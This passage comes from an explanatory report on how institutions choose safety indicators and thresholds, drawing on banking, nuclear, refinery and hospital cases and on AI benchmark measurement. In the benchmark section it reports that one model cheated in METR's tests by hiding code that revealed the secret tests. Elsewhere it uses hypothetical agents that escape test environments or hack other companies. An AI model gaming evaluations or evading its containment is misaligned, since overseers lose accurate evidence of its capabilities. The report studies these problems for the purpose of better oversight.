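The first sum penalises gaps between the trend and the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. The smoothing parameter *λ* sets the balance between them. Economists usually set it to 1,600 for quarterly data on business cycles. The Basel guide uses 400,000, which suits cycles about four times as long and makes the trend's slope change very slowly. The filter is also *one-sided*, meaning that the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter, so an authority can calculate it at the time.

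If the gap is *g* percentage points, the suggested buffer is

- 0% if *g* is 2 or less,
- 2.5% × (*g* − 2) / 8 if *g* is between 2 and 10,
- 2.5% if *g* is 10 or more.

For example, suppose credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%. The gap is 6 points, halfway between 2 and 10, so the suggested buffer is 1.25%.

In Britain the guide would have called for a buffer from 2002, five years before the crisis, and it would also have called for one before the two earlier crises. That was early enough, but the guide's buffer stopped at 2.5%. The Bank of England later estimated that banks would have needed between 3.5% and 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending.

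The guide is less useful for deciding when to release the buffer. In a crisis, GDP can fall quickly while debts remain, so the credit-to-GDP gap may keep rising just when banks need relief. In the year to mid-2020, the UK gap rose from −10.1 to 2.3 points, although credit grew by only 4.9%. Under the formula, that gap was just large enough to imply a buffer above zero, three months after the FPC had cut the rate to zero.

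### Missed crises and false alarms

Researchers chose the gap by comparing it with other candidates on past crises. Using data from many countries over several decades, they set a threshold for each candidate and counted how often it was crossed in the few years before a crisis and how often in quiet times. A lower threshold catches more crises but produces more false alarms.

In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 yearly readings from many countries were followed by a crisis within three years.

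| Threshold | Correct alarms (of 40) | Missed | False alarms (of 960) | Noise-to-signal ratio | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32 | 20% | 240 (25%) | 0.31 | 12% |
| Middle | 28 | 30% | 96 (10%) | 0.14 | 23% |
| High | 16 | 60% | 24 (2.5%) | 0.06 | 40% |

The *noise-to-signal ratio* is the rate of false alarms in quiet times divided by the rate of correct alarms before crises. The high threshold has the lowest ratio, but it misses 60% of the dangerous years. To avoid this problem, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) considered only thresholds that predicted at least two-thirds of crises, then chose the one with the lowest ratio. In the example, that rule selects the middle threshold. They found that the credit-to-GDP gap was the best indicator for deciding when to build up capital, and that other measures, such as interest margins on loans, were better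 for deciding when to release it.

Another method, which Alessi and Detken used in 2011, makes the authority state how much it minds each kind of error. It minimises

loss = *θ* × (share missed) + (1 − *θ*) × (share of false alarms),

where *θ* is the weight on missed crises. At *θ* = 0.5, the losses for the three thresholds are 0.23, 0.20 and 0.31, so the middle one is best. At *θ* = 0.8 they are 0.21, 0.26 and 0.49, and the low one is best. The data are the same in both cases. The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on a judgement about costs, which a board or regulator should make openly rather than leave to whoever runs the test.

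Most alarms in the example are false even at the high threshold, because crises are rare. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. One set of studies cited by the Bank of England found that raising capital requirements by one percentage point would lower GDP by between 0.05% and 0.35% in the short run. That loss is small compared with the loss from a banking crisis, so an authority can tolerate many false alarms. A developer could similarly give the same AI test a low threshold for extra monitoring and a higher one for halting development.

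Testing many candidate indicators on the same few crises also favors those that scored well by luck. Not every study supports the top-scoring indicator. Barrell and Karim (2012) found little evidence that the ratio of credit to GDP affects how often crises occur in richer OECD countries, though they found some role for it in emerging economies.

### Is the gap reliable in real time?

Edge and Meisenzahl, then economists at the Federal Reserve, argued in 2011 that policymakers can't measure the gap reliably when they need it. As with the Federal Reserve's labour market index, the problem is mainly the trend. At the end of a series, the filter can't distinguish a temporary boom from the start of a higher path. Once later data arrive, a two-sided filter, which uses data from both before and after each quarter, may produce a quite different trend. They found that for the United States, the resulting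 revisions to the gap were as large as the gap itself.

In the earlier example, credit was 150% of GDP and the trend was 144%. If later data raised the trend for that quarter to 149%, the gap would fall from 6 points to 1, and the suggested buffer would fall from 1.25% to zero. Banks would have held extra capital, and perhaps lent less, because of a boom that the revised figures no longer show.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee that wrote Basel III, replied in 2014 that this criticism applies the wrong standard. They argued that the gap is meant to warn of crises, so it doesn't have to match a trend that becomes visible only years later. The studies that supported the gap had used the one-sided trend, so its record of warnings already included the error that Edge and Meisenzahl described.

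The reply is convincing about the trend, but it doesn't address another source of revision. The Bank of England has published the average gap for 2006 in successive editions of its table, using a one-sided filter with the same smoothing parameter each time. The figure has changed considerably between editions, even though later years can't affect a one-sided trend.

| Edition | Average gap in 2006 | Buffer the formula would suggest |
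|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | 5.8 points | 1.2% |
| December 2020 | 7.3 points | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 10.4 points | 2.5% |

The likely causes are revised statistics and changes in what counts as credit. By 2025, for example, the Bank excluded student loans. In 2014 it had reported that data revisions tended to have little effect on the British gap. All three figures would have justified a buffer in 2006, but the suggested size doubled. This supports using the gap more to decide whether to act than to decide how much to do.

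If credit grows steadily for many years, the trend rises with it, and the gap can stay small while debts become dangerous. Because the trend adjusts slowly, it also stays high after a long boom ends. At the end of 2024, British credit was 119.6% of GDP, 17.9 points below its trend. If the trend stayed where it was, the ratio could rise by almost 20 points before the formula produced a buffer above zero.

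### How authorities use the gap now

The formula has suggested a British buffer of zero for most of the FPC's existence. The Bank of England's *FPC record December 2025* (2025) reports that the committee still kept the rate at 2%, while noting that household and corporate debt was low.

The FPC had decided not to wait for its indicators to worsen before setting a buffer. Under the policy the Bank of England published in 2016, it expected to set a buffer of about 1% in normal conditions, and in December 2019 it raised this to about 2%. It had noticed that many of its indicators did not look worrying until 2004 or later. With a 12-month delay before any increase took effect, a committee starting from 1% would probably have been too late. A buffer already in place also helps with shocks that no credit indicator could predict, such as the pandemic. Sweden, the Netherlands, Australia and Ireland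 have since adopted similar policies.

The Bank of England found that 89 countries reported having a framework for the buffer by 2023, and that more than 20 of them had actively varied the rate. Some countries explain their decisions mainly through one measure, usually a version of the gap, while others use a composite index or a wider range of indicators. Hong Kong gives more weight to the ratio of property prices to rents, and Norway monitors the cost of insuring the debt of foreign banks that operate there. These countries generally use the indicators to inform their judgement.

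The European rules let the FPC depart from the formula, but required it to publish the formula's result every quarter and explain its decision with reference to that result. A developer's board could adopt the same rule for indicators that are too rough to trigger action by themselves. When one crossed its threshold, the board could choose not to act, but would have to explain why in writing.

### What AI has no record of

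Financial-stability authorities rely on a long record of failures to choose and maintain their indicators. The Bank of England's chart of the British credit gap starts in 1963, and Schularick and Taylor's research on credit growth and financial crises covers many countries from 1870 onward. Even so, specialists still disagree about how well the best single indicator works.

There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a developer can't calculate what share of them an indicator would have missed. It can test indicators against lesser incidents, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, but the signs that precede those may not precede a catastrophe.

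The developer can still count false alarms, since every time a model crosses a threshold without causing harm, it looks like one. If the developer adjusts its thresholds based on experience, it will see only the errors that give it reason to loosen them. The memory of the 2008 financial crisis gives the FPC a reason to resist that pressure.

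## What happened to safety indicators in nuclear power, chemical plants and hospitals

Serious accidents are rare at nuclear and chemical plants, but when something goes wrong, investigators can compare the plant's actual condition with the numbers its managers had been watching. In hospitals, so many people wait for treatment every month that researchers can measure how a target affects them. Researchers can also compare countries, because in the early 2000s England enforced its hospital targets far more harshly than Scotland or Wales did.

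### How the United States rates its reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. It rates each reactor every three months, whereas the previous system did so about once every two years, according to *Reactor Oversight Process*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Plant owners compile the indicators, such as how often a reactor has shut down unexpectedly, and the NRC validates them, according to an NRC brochure. *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, also by the Union of Concerned Scientists, lists 24 areas, made up of 17 indicators and inspectors' findings in seven fields.

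Each indicator has a colour. According to an NRC manual, green means the plant needs no extra oversight, white means it may get some, yellow means the NRC will take specific action, and red means an unacceptable loss of safety margin. Inspectors' findings receive the same four colours, and the NRC intends crossing a threshold to have a similar meaning for indicators and inspection findings. Together, the colours place the reactor in one column of a table called the Action Matrix, which determines how the NRC responds.

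| Column | The NRC's name for it | What the plant can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee Response | Baseline oversight only |
| 2 | Regulatory Response | Extra scrutiny from the NRC's regional office |
| 3 | Degraded Performance | Extra scrutiny from the NRC's regional office |
| 4 | Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Heightened attention from headquarters |
| 5 | Unacceptable Performance | Heightened attention from headquarters |

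*Reactor Performance* (2024), by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, covers reactors' columns in the NRC's public ratings for 93 consecutive quarters, from the end of 2000 to the end of 2023. The NRC set no yellow or red threshold for certain indicators because it could not tie them directly to data on risk. An AI developer that lacks such data could also leave thresholds blank, since a guessed threshold looks as authoritative as a well-founded one.

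#### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In February 2002 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio shut down to refuel. On 5 March workers doing repairs found a cavity in the head of the reactor vessel, the steel lid that helps keep radioactive material inside. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten into the steel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, calls this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear power plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

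Scheduled inspections of the nozzles in the vessel head revealed the corrosion, according to an NRC inspection report (2002). The plant's colour-coded indicators did not reveal it that winter. The NRC moved the plant to a special form of oversight only because of the discovery.

Inspections had also missed the problem for some time. GAO concluded that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion but didn't, because its oversight had not produced accurate information about the plant. Inspectors had known of signs of leaking tubes and corrosion, and the NRC had let the plant delay a shutdown intended to check for cracked tubes.

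The most telling sign came from routine maintenance, outside any formal set of indicators. In 1999, staff had to clean boric acid and corrosion deposits off the plant's air coolers nine times, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. The owner, FirstEnergy, thought the coolers themselves were corroding. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it later acknowledged to regulators that staff had noticed each problem but not what the problems meant together. A developer's maintenance records might contain a similar sign, for example if engineers had to restart the system that monitors its agents nine times in a month.

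An investigation like this can show that a set of indicators missed a grave fault, and often why, but not how common such misses are, because investigators look at a plant after something has gone wrong. Hindsight also makes the coolers look more significant than they did in 1999, when they were one of many things that needed cleaning.

#### When nearly everything is green

Nearly all of the NRC's indicator readings are green. This could mean that American reactors are well run, that the thresholds are too lenient, or that the indicators don't respond to the faults that matter. The share of green readings alone is almost no help in telling which is true.

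Suppose that 2% of reactors (an invented figure) have a serious hidden fault, and that one set of indicators usually detects it while another rarely does.

| | Good set | Nearly blind set |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reactors that show a colour other than green | 80% | 10% |
| Sound reactors that show a colour other than green | 1% | 1% |
| All reactors that are entirely green | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| Chance that a green reactor has the fault | 0.4% | 1.8% |

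About 97 of 100 reactors would be rated green with the good set of indicators and 99 with the blind set, a difference too small to notice. But a green rating from the good set lowers the probability of a hidden fault by four-fifths, while one from the blind set barely changes it.

Someone has to inspect reactors whose indicators are green to find out whether they are safe or the indicators are missing faults. The NRC's baseline programme does this by inspecting every plant, however good its numbers are. If inspectors regularly find serious faults at green plants, the indicators are missing them. But extra inspections go to plants that already have bad readings or have had an incident, so faults that the indicators can't detect also get less scrutiny. An AI developer could guard against this by having outsiders examine it thoroughly in randomly chosen quarters, whether or not any indicator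 has crossed its threshold.

Col ­ours also discard information. If white starts at three unexpected shutdowns, a plant that goes from none to two stays green. The committee should see the numbers as well, because they may keep changing long after the colours stop changing.

### Texas City and the injury rate

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Some of the safety figures BP tracked had been improving, and it had made significant progress in *personal safety*, which covers slips, trips and falls. It had not made the same progress in *process safety*, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions.

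At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), BP formed and funded an independent panel to examine its five US refineries. The 11-member panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, reported in January 2007. It concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel said that reliance on these rates, together with a poor understanding of process safety, had created a "false sense of confidence" (quoted in the blog Spewing Forth, 2007).

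The injury rate missed many safety problems. According to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, consultants working for the panel found that BP had ignored dangerously thin pipes, carried out equipment tests late or improperly, and failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries. These problems can persist from day to day without injuring anyone, so a refinery can reduce its injuries by enforcing the use of handrails and hard hats even while its pipes get thinner.

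The Department of Energy's *Safety Culture Weakness Cited in BP Accident* (2007), an advisory to US government sites, notes that BP tracked some measures relevant to process safety but did not understand or accept what they showed. Adding the right indicator is therefore only part of the remedy, because a board may well trust a familiar number that is improving over an unfamiliar one that is getting worse.

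#### Why the easy count wins

Injury rates are attractive as a safety indicator because injuries are common enough to count. Suppose a hypothetical refinery has 40 minor injuries a year and expects a major explosion once in 50 years. If a safety campaign cuts injuries to 20, the improvement is visible within a year. If poor maintenance doubles the risk of an explosion to once in 25 years, the chance of avoiding one for the next five years falls only from about 90% to 82%. The refinery will probably go those five years without an explosion either way, and its managers could point to the falling injury rate as the reason.

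The Baker Panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five refineries, although the disaster happened at only one. Judging the other four by their lack of explosions would have been almost as misleading as judging them by their injury rate.

The panel can establish that BP misread its injury data and that serious hazards existed while injury rates were improving. It did not compare BP with refineries that had similar injury rates and sound equipment, so its report does not show that injury rates and process safety are generally unrelated. They may be connected in one direction. Oil & Gas Journal's *Asset-performance management helps US refiners comply with Baker Report* claims that manufacturers have found that attention to process safety improves personal safety, but not necessarily the reverse.

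#### Four tiers of events

The panel recommended that BP create an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators for process safety and update it periodically, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*. It also wanted an independent monitor to report to BP's board every year for at least five years. According to SafetyNow's *Oil safety culture lessons from the BP disaster*, the panel asked BP to work with the rest of the industry on a common set of indicators.

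The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, published such a set in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It sorts indicators into four tiers, from the most serious events to the everyday work that prevents them. The last column of this table gives invented equivalents for an AI developer.

| Tier | What a refinery counts | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
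|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of hazardous material with greater consequences | An agent breaks into another company's systems |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | An agent leaves its test environment but does no damage |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure valve that has to open | A monitor blocks an agent's attempt to leave |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management, such as overdue equipment tests | Security tests that engineers have not done on time |

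Because accidents are rare, the tiers also count events that can lead to one. Suppose a refinery normally has one Tier 1 event and 100 Tier 3 events a year, and poor maintenance doubles both rates. If the events are independent, there is a 41% chance of no more than one Tier 1 event in the next year, so the change may go unnoticed. But there would be about 50 Tier 3 events in the first quarter instead of the usual 25, far more than chance would normally produce.

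Tier 3 events are also weaker evidence of a coming disaster, and their number depends on how carefully staff record them. The count may rise at a site that encourages reporting, even as the site becomes safer. API therefore intends companies to report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly under common definitions, and to use Tiers 3 and 4 mainly within each site. AI developers could divide their indicators the same way, with a few shared definitions for serious incidents and more freedom in how each company tracks its safeguards.

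HSE's guide for chemical plants, HSG254, predates the Baker Panel's report. It bases indicators on each safety control instead of the severity of an event, and pairs a leading indicator with a lagging one, which it calls "dual assurance". For thinning pipes, the leading indicator could be the share of thickness checks that staff complete on time, and the lagging one the number of leaks. An injury rate would not qualify as either, because it doesn't show whether this control works. Under this method, BP would have had to identify the hazard before choosing an indicator.

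Neither document is evidence that its method prevents explosions. Explosions are rare enough that a company would need data from many refineries over many years to tell whether a method prevents them.

### England's hospital targets

Hospitals have enough events to test safety indicators properly. From 2001 the English government gave hospitals, and later ambulance services, an annual rating of zero to three stars. The ratings drew on about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets" for waiting times mattered most. The government gave managers of top-rated organisations more independence and publicly shamed the worst performers, a system critics called "targets and terror". In the first year, six of the 12 chief executives whose hospitals received no stars lost their jobs.

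#### Ambulances and the eight-minute line

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening ("category A") within eight minutes. Scottish data gave good reason to choose speed. Of the people whose hearts had stopped and whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes, 6% survived to leave hospital. Researchers estimated that reaching them within eight or five minutes would have raised survival to between 8% and 10%.

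The reported performance of English ambulance services improved sharply after they were given star ratings. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that in 2000–01, before the ratings, three of 32 services met the target for reaching the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and in 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without the ratings, and their services still reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. England had no target for reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes, and the share reached in that time barely improved.

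Some of the improvement was false. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that an official inspectorate found signs in about a third of services that staff had "corrected" the response times of late ambulances. Normally, the number of calls declines unevenly as response times get longer, with no jump at any particular minute. At some services, the number spiked at eight minutes and was suspiciously low just after.

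The inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls answered between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes and extended it to predict how many should fall between 8:01 and 9:00. They then checked whether the recorded number was outside the range expected by chance. If the line predicts between 250 and 350 calls and the service recorded 90, someone has probably changed the times of the missing calls. A developer that aims to raise alerts within 30 minutes could run the same test on its log. Spikes need careful interpretation, though, because one ambulance service had them at every minute as a result of staff rounding the times.

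The inspectorate estimated that the worst corrections had raised performance by at most 6%, compared with gains of up to 20%. Bevan and Hamblin concluded that the improvement was substantial after allowing for false records. But the estimate covers only the altered times. Services also disagreed about which emergency calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in category A ranged from below 10% to above 50%. A service could look faster by putting difficult calls in another category, although the inspectorate found hard evidence of this only once.

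The cheating continued after it was discovered. In 2006 government auditors found that six of 31 ambulance services had not recorded response times accurately. Staff at the Wiltshire service changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls in 2005 and 2006, up to three years after the inspectorate had identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

#### England and Scotland compared

England's waiting lists for planned operations provide the strongest evidence about targets. The government set a maximum wait of 18 months for March 2001 and lowered it in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland had the same health policy as England until 1999 but didn't adopt the English regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues used this difference to estimate the policy's effect in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2007).

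Their method compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before).

Suppose the share of patients who had waited more than six months fell from 28% to 21% in England and rose from 20% to 21% in Scotland. The estimated effect would be England's change minus Scotland's, or −7 − 1 = −8 percentage points. These figures are invented. The table gives the lower of the study's actual estimates.

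| Patients who had waited more than | Fall in England relative to Scotland | Fall as a share of the level in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 points | about 20% |
| 9 months | 4 points | about 35% |
| 12 months | 2 to 3 points | about 60% |

The calculation is valid only if waits in the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel. Propper and colleagues found no significant difference in the trends before 1999, and the effect remained when they allowed for health spending, staffing and the population's health. But the comparison covers only two countries, so some other change in England at the same time could account for part of the effect. In *Naming & Shaming*, Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) made a similar comparison with Wales and also found that the English regime reduced waits.

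An indicator can mislead without anyone falsifying records if its definition leaves out too many cases. Scotland's published waiting figures excluded patients who had postponed treatment or whose cases had low priority, among others. In December 2002 almost 109,000 people were waiting, but the published total was below 79,000, which left out more than a quarter of them. By the official count, hardly anyone waited more than a year. With the excluded patients added back, many did, and Scotland would have missed its target.

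#### The search for hidden harm

Shorter waits might have come at the expense of care that nobody measured, as the multitask argument predicts. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008; journal version 2010), a second study, looked for this effect. Waits fell by 13 days on average and by 55 days at the 90th percentile, while the shortest waits rose by about a day.

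English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment than expected from the comparison with Scotland. The researchers found no sign that hospitals had made room for them by sending patients home earlier or admitting fewer emergencies. They found no decline in quality when they looked at deaths, and some outcomes improved. Hospitals manipulated their waiting lists to some extent by suspending or removing patients, but the researchers found no evidence that this harmed patients' health.

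This result favours targets, which is rather surprising given how much managers had to lose by missing them. But it concerns national averages and harms that those measures could detect. Bevan and Hood describe a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years, a harm that would not appear in death rates, length of stay or the number of emergencies. The policy may have done no measurable damage on average and still have caused patients at one hospital to lose their sight.

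Emergency departments also had a target, to deal with patients within four hours. A study whose abstract is quoted in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) estimated that the policy cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their deaths by 14%. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, at considerable cost. The researchers estimated these effects from the way visits bunched around the four-hour mark, a pattern that can also suggest gaming. Their evidence that the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the extra admissions, is only suggestive.

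Patient surveys give another check on the waiting times hospitals reported. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said the same. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients' answers did show some improvement.

The national comparisons cannot separate the effects of the target, the threat to managers' jobs and the publicity, because England introduced all three together. An experiment in Wisconsin, which Bevan and Hamblin describe, better isolates the effect of publicity. Researchers published the quality ratings of one group of hospitals, gave a second group its ratings privately and gave a third group no ratings. Hospitals with public ratings made significantly greater efforts to improve than the others. The ratings did not affect how many patients these hospitals attracted,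 but managers cared about their reputations.

#### Why waiting times worked better than injury rates

A long wait is itself part of the harm that the English government wanted to reduce, so shortening it helps the patient even if nothing else changes. BP's injury rate also measured injuries directly, but it failed when managers used it to judge the risk of explosions. For a developer, the time it takes to stop an agent that has left its test environment closely measures the harm. The agent's score on a fixed set of hacking exercises is a less direct measure, so setting a target for it would need more caution.

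Researchers could also check England's waiting times against hospital records, patient surveys and data from another country. The government's own checks were much weaker. Bevan and Hood call the lack of systematic auditing an "audit hole", and suspect that ministers had little interest in discovering that their successes were false. They recommend independent audits of the data, random inspections, and some uncertainty about when and how measurement will happen. Inspectors who visit in person may also hear things from staff that no dataset contains.

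For ambulances, Bevan and Hamblin recommend adding a measure of patient outcomes, such as how often crews restart a stopped heart. If response times improve but that figure doesn't, someone should ask how the service achieved its times. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, a later review changed the target itself, shortening the limit from eight minutes to seven and measuring the time until the right vehicle arrived. Times from before and after the change aren't directly comparable, but a service can no longer meet the target by sending whatever vehicle is nearest.

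## What statistical studies of AI benchmarks show about keeping a series alive

AI tests usually saturate in one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A developer that wants a ten-year record of what its models can do therefore has to link results from many tests, and each link can introduce errors.

### How quickly tests run out

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

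Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like environments that are new to the model. The best model scored 0.5% at its release in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. Neither benchmark is a safety test, but they show that a low first score doesn't guarantee a test will stay useful for long. A developer whose models score 5% on a new hacking test should start building the test's replacement at once.

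Headline tests also change quickly. TheZvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's November 2026 graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra. Eight of the nine names include a version number, and the list does not include FrontierMath or ARC-AGI-3.

### The time horizon and its ceiling

The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR estimates it by running the agent on more than a hundred software tasks and fitting a curve of its success rate against the human times.

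METR's time-horizon measure dates from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR can only measure horizons up to about the length of its longest tasks, although the measure itself, unlike a percentage score, has no maximum and so looks well suited to a long series. METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated. By March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the set has few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for those are more often guesses. On 8 May, little more than three months after the expansion, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

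The estimates made after the expansion generally fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). But METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old series, partly because some were no longer available. Developers who want to link an old test to a new one have to keep their old models available.

#### Three values for one model

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. For example, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

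| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR (2026) did not consider any of these values robust. It used the long-term trend and benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of others. So when the indicator failed, the evaluator relied partly on numbers from the company it was evaluating. OpenAI also had the right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says OpenAI's review did not change any conclusions.

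Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure what work a customer could give the model. But it makes a model that cheats more look less capable, even though the skill of finding a secret test would also help a hacker. A board that follows the time horizon should therefore see the cheating rate beside it. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the instructions can also affect that rate, so both need to stay fixed.

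#### The series after the ceiling

METR published a new reading in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

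METR also added tasks that a computer can't mark. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Adding these tasks is the opposite of measurability drift, because the indicators take expert time to collect.

A longer series can still measure the wrong thing. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real research, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a board could read the trend correctly and still overestimate how much of its research AI can do.

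### When the test itself is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 of them that models often failed. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A programmer who solved all 500 problems correctly could score as low as 84% if the faulty tests rejected their solutions to those 82.

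Faults like these can make a saturated benchmark look as if models have stopped improving. If the best models all stop at about 80%, a developer may think there is room for another 20 points when there is almost none. The developer can find out with little effort by checking the problems that every model fails.

But such a check misses faults that raise scores, because those are in the problems that models pass. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. The two faults can partly cancel out and leave an average that looks plausible. An auditor should therefore sample passes as well as failures. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, and found it faulty too.

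In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems and left 43 of the original 50 in Tier 4. The rise in Tier 4 scores from 5% to 97.6% therefore compares results on different sets of problems, but the corrections can't explain much of it. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to solve, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest.

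The organisations that ran these audits had a direct interest in the results, since OpenAI's models compete on coding benchmarks and Epoch wrote FrontierMath. Both published findings that made the tests look worse, which is somewhat reassuring. For a standing set, it would be better to schedule audits in advance, because a developer is most likely to look for faults in a test after a bad result.

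### One model, two scores

Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the task and manages what it can see of its earlier work. The lower score used the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness. The higher one used a harness with features that OpenAI had designed, which rival developers can't use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

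A developer that switched harnesses between two quarters could therefore report a rise of 37 points without changing its model. The indicator's definition has to specify the harness, along with the number of attempts, the time limit and the computing power allowed.

The score from the standard harness is better for comparing companies or following a trend. The higher score is more relevant to a threshold for dangerous capabilities, because a criminal with a stolen model would use the best harness available. A developer could keep one fixed harness for the trend and make a separate best effort to see whether the model can reach the threshold.

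### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests

Splicing works badly for percentage scores near their limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by using *item response theory*, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a version of the index that combined 41 benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

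expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The test's slope determines how quickly scores change with capability around that point. On ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, a model needs about 13 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, it needs about 35.

In this invented example, three tests have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0, 3 and 6.

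| Model's capability | Easy test (0) | Middle test (3) | Hard test (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 12% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 98% | 73% |

None of these models scores between 10% and 90% on both the easy and the hard test, but the middle test connects the two tests. In practice, a developer would start with the scores and work backwards, first converting each score *p* to *log-odds*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which equals *C* − *D* when the slope is 1.

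The weakest model's scores of 73% and 12% on the first two tests become 1 and −2, so the middle test is 3 units harder than the easy one. The second model also scores 73% and 12%, but on the middle and hard tests, so the hard test is another 3 units harder. The strongest model scores 73% on the hard test, so its capability is 7, which is 1 unit above that test's difficulty of 6. The developer can say that the strongest model is 6 units more capable than the weakest, even if the two never took the same test.

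The method also solves the problem in the earlier example, where a model scored 96% on an old hacking test and 30% on a new one. If both tests have the same slope, a later model that scores 40% on the new test has an expected score of 97.4% on the old one, not 128%.

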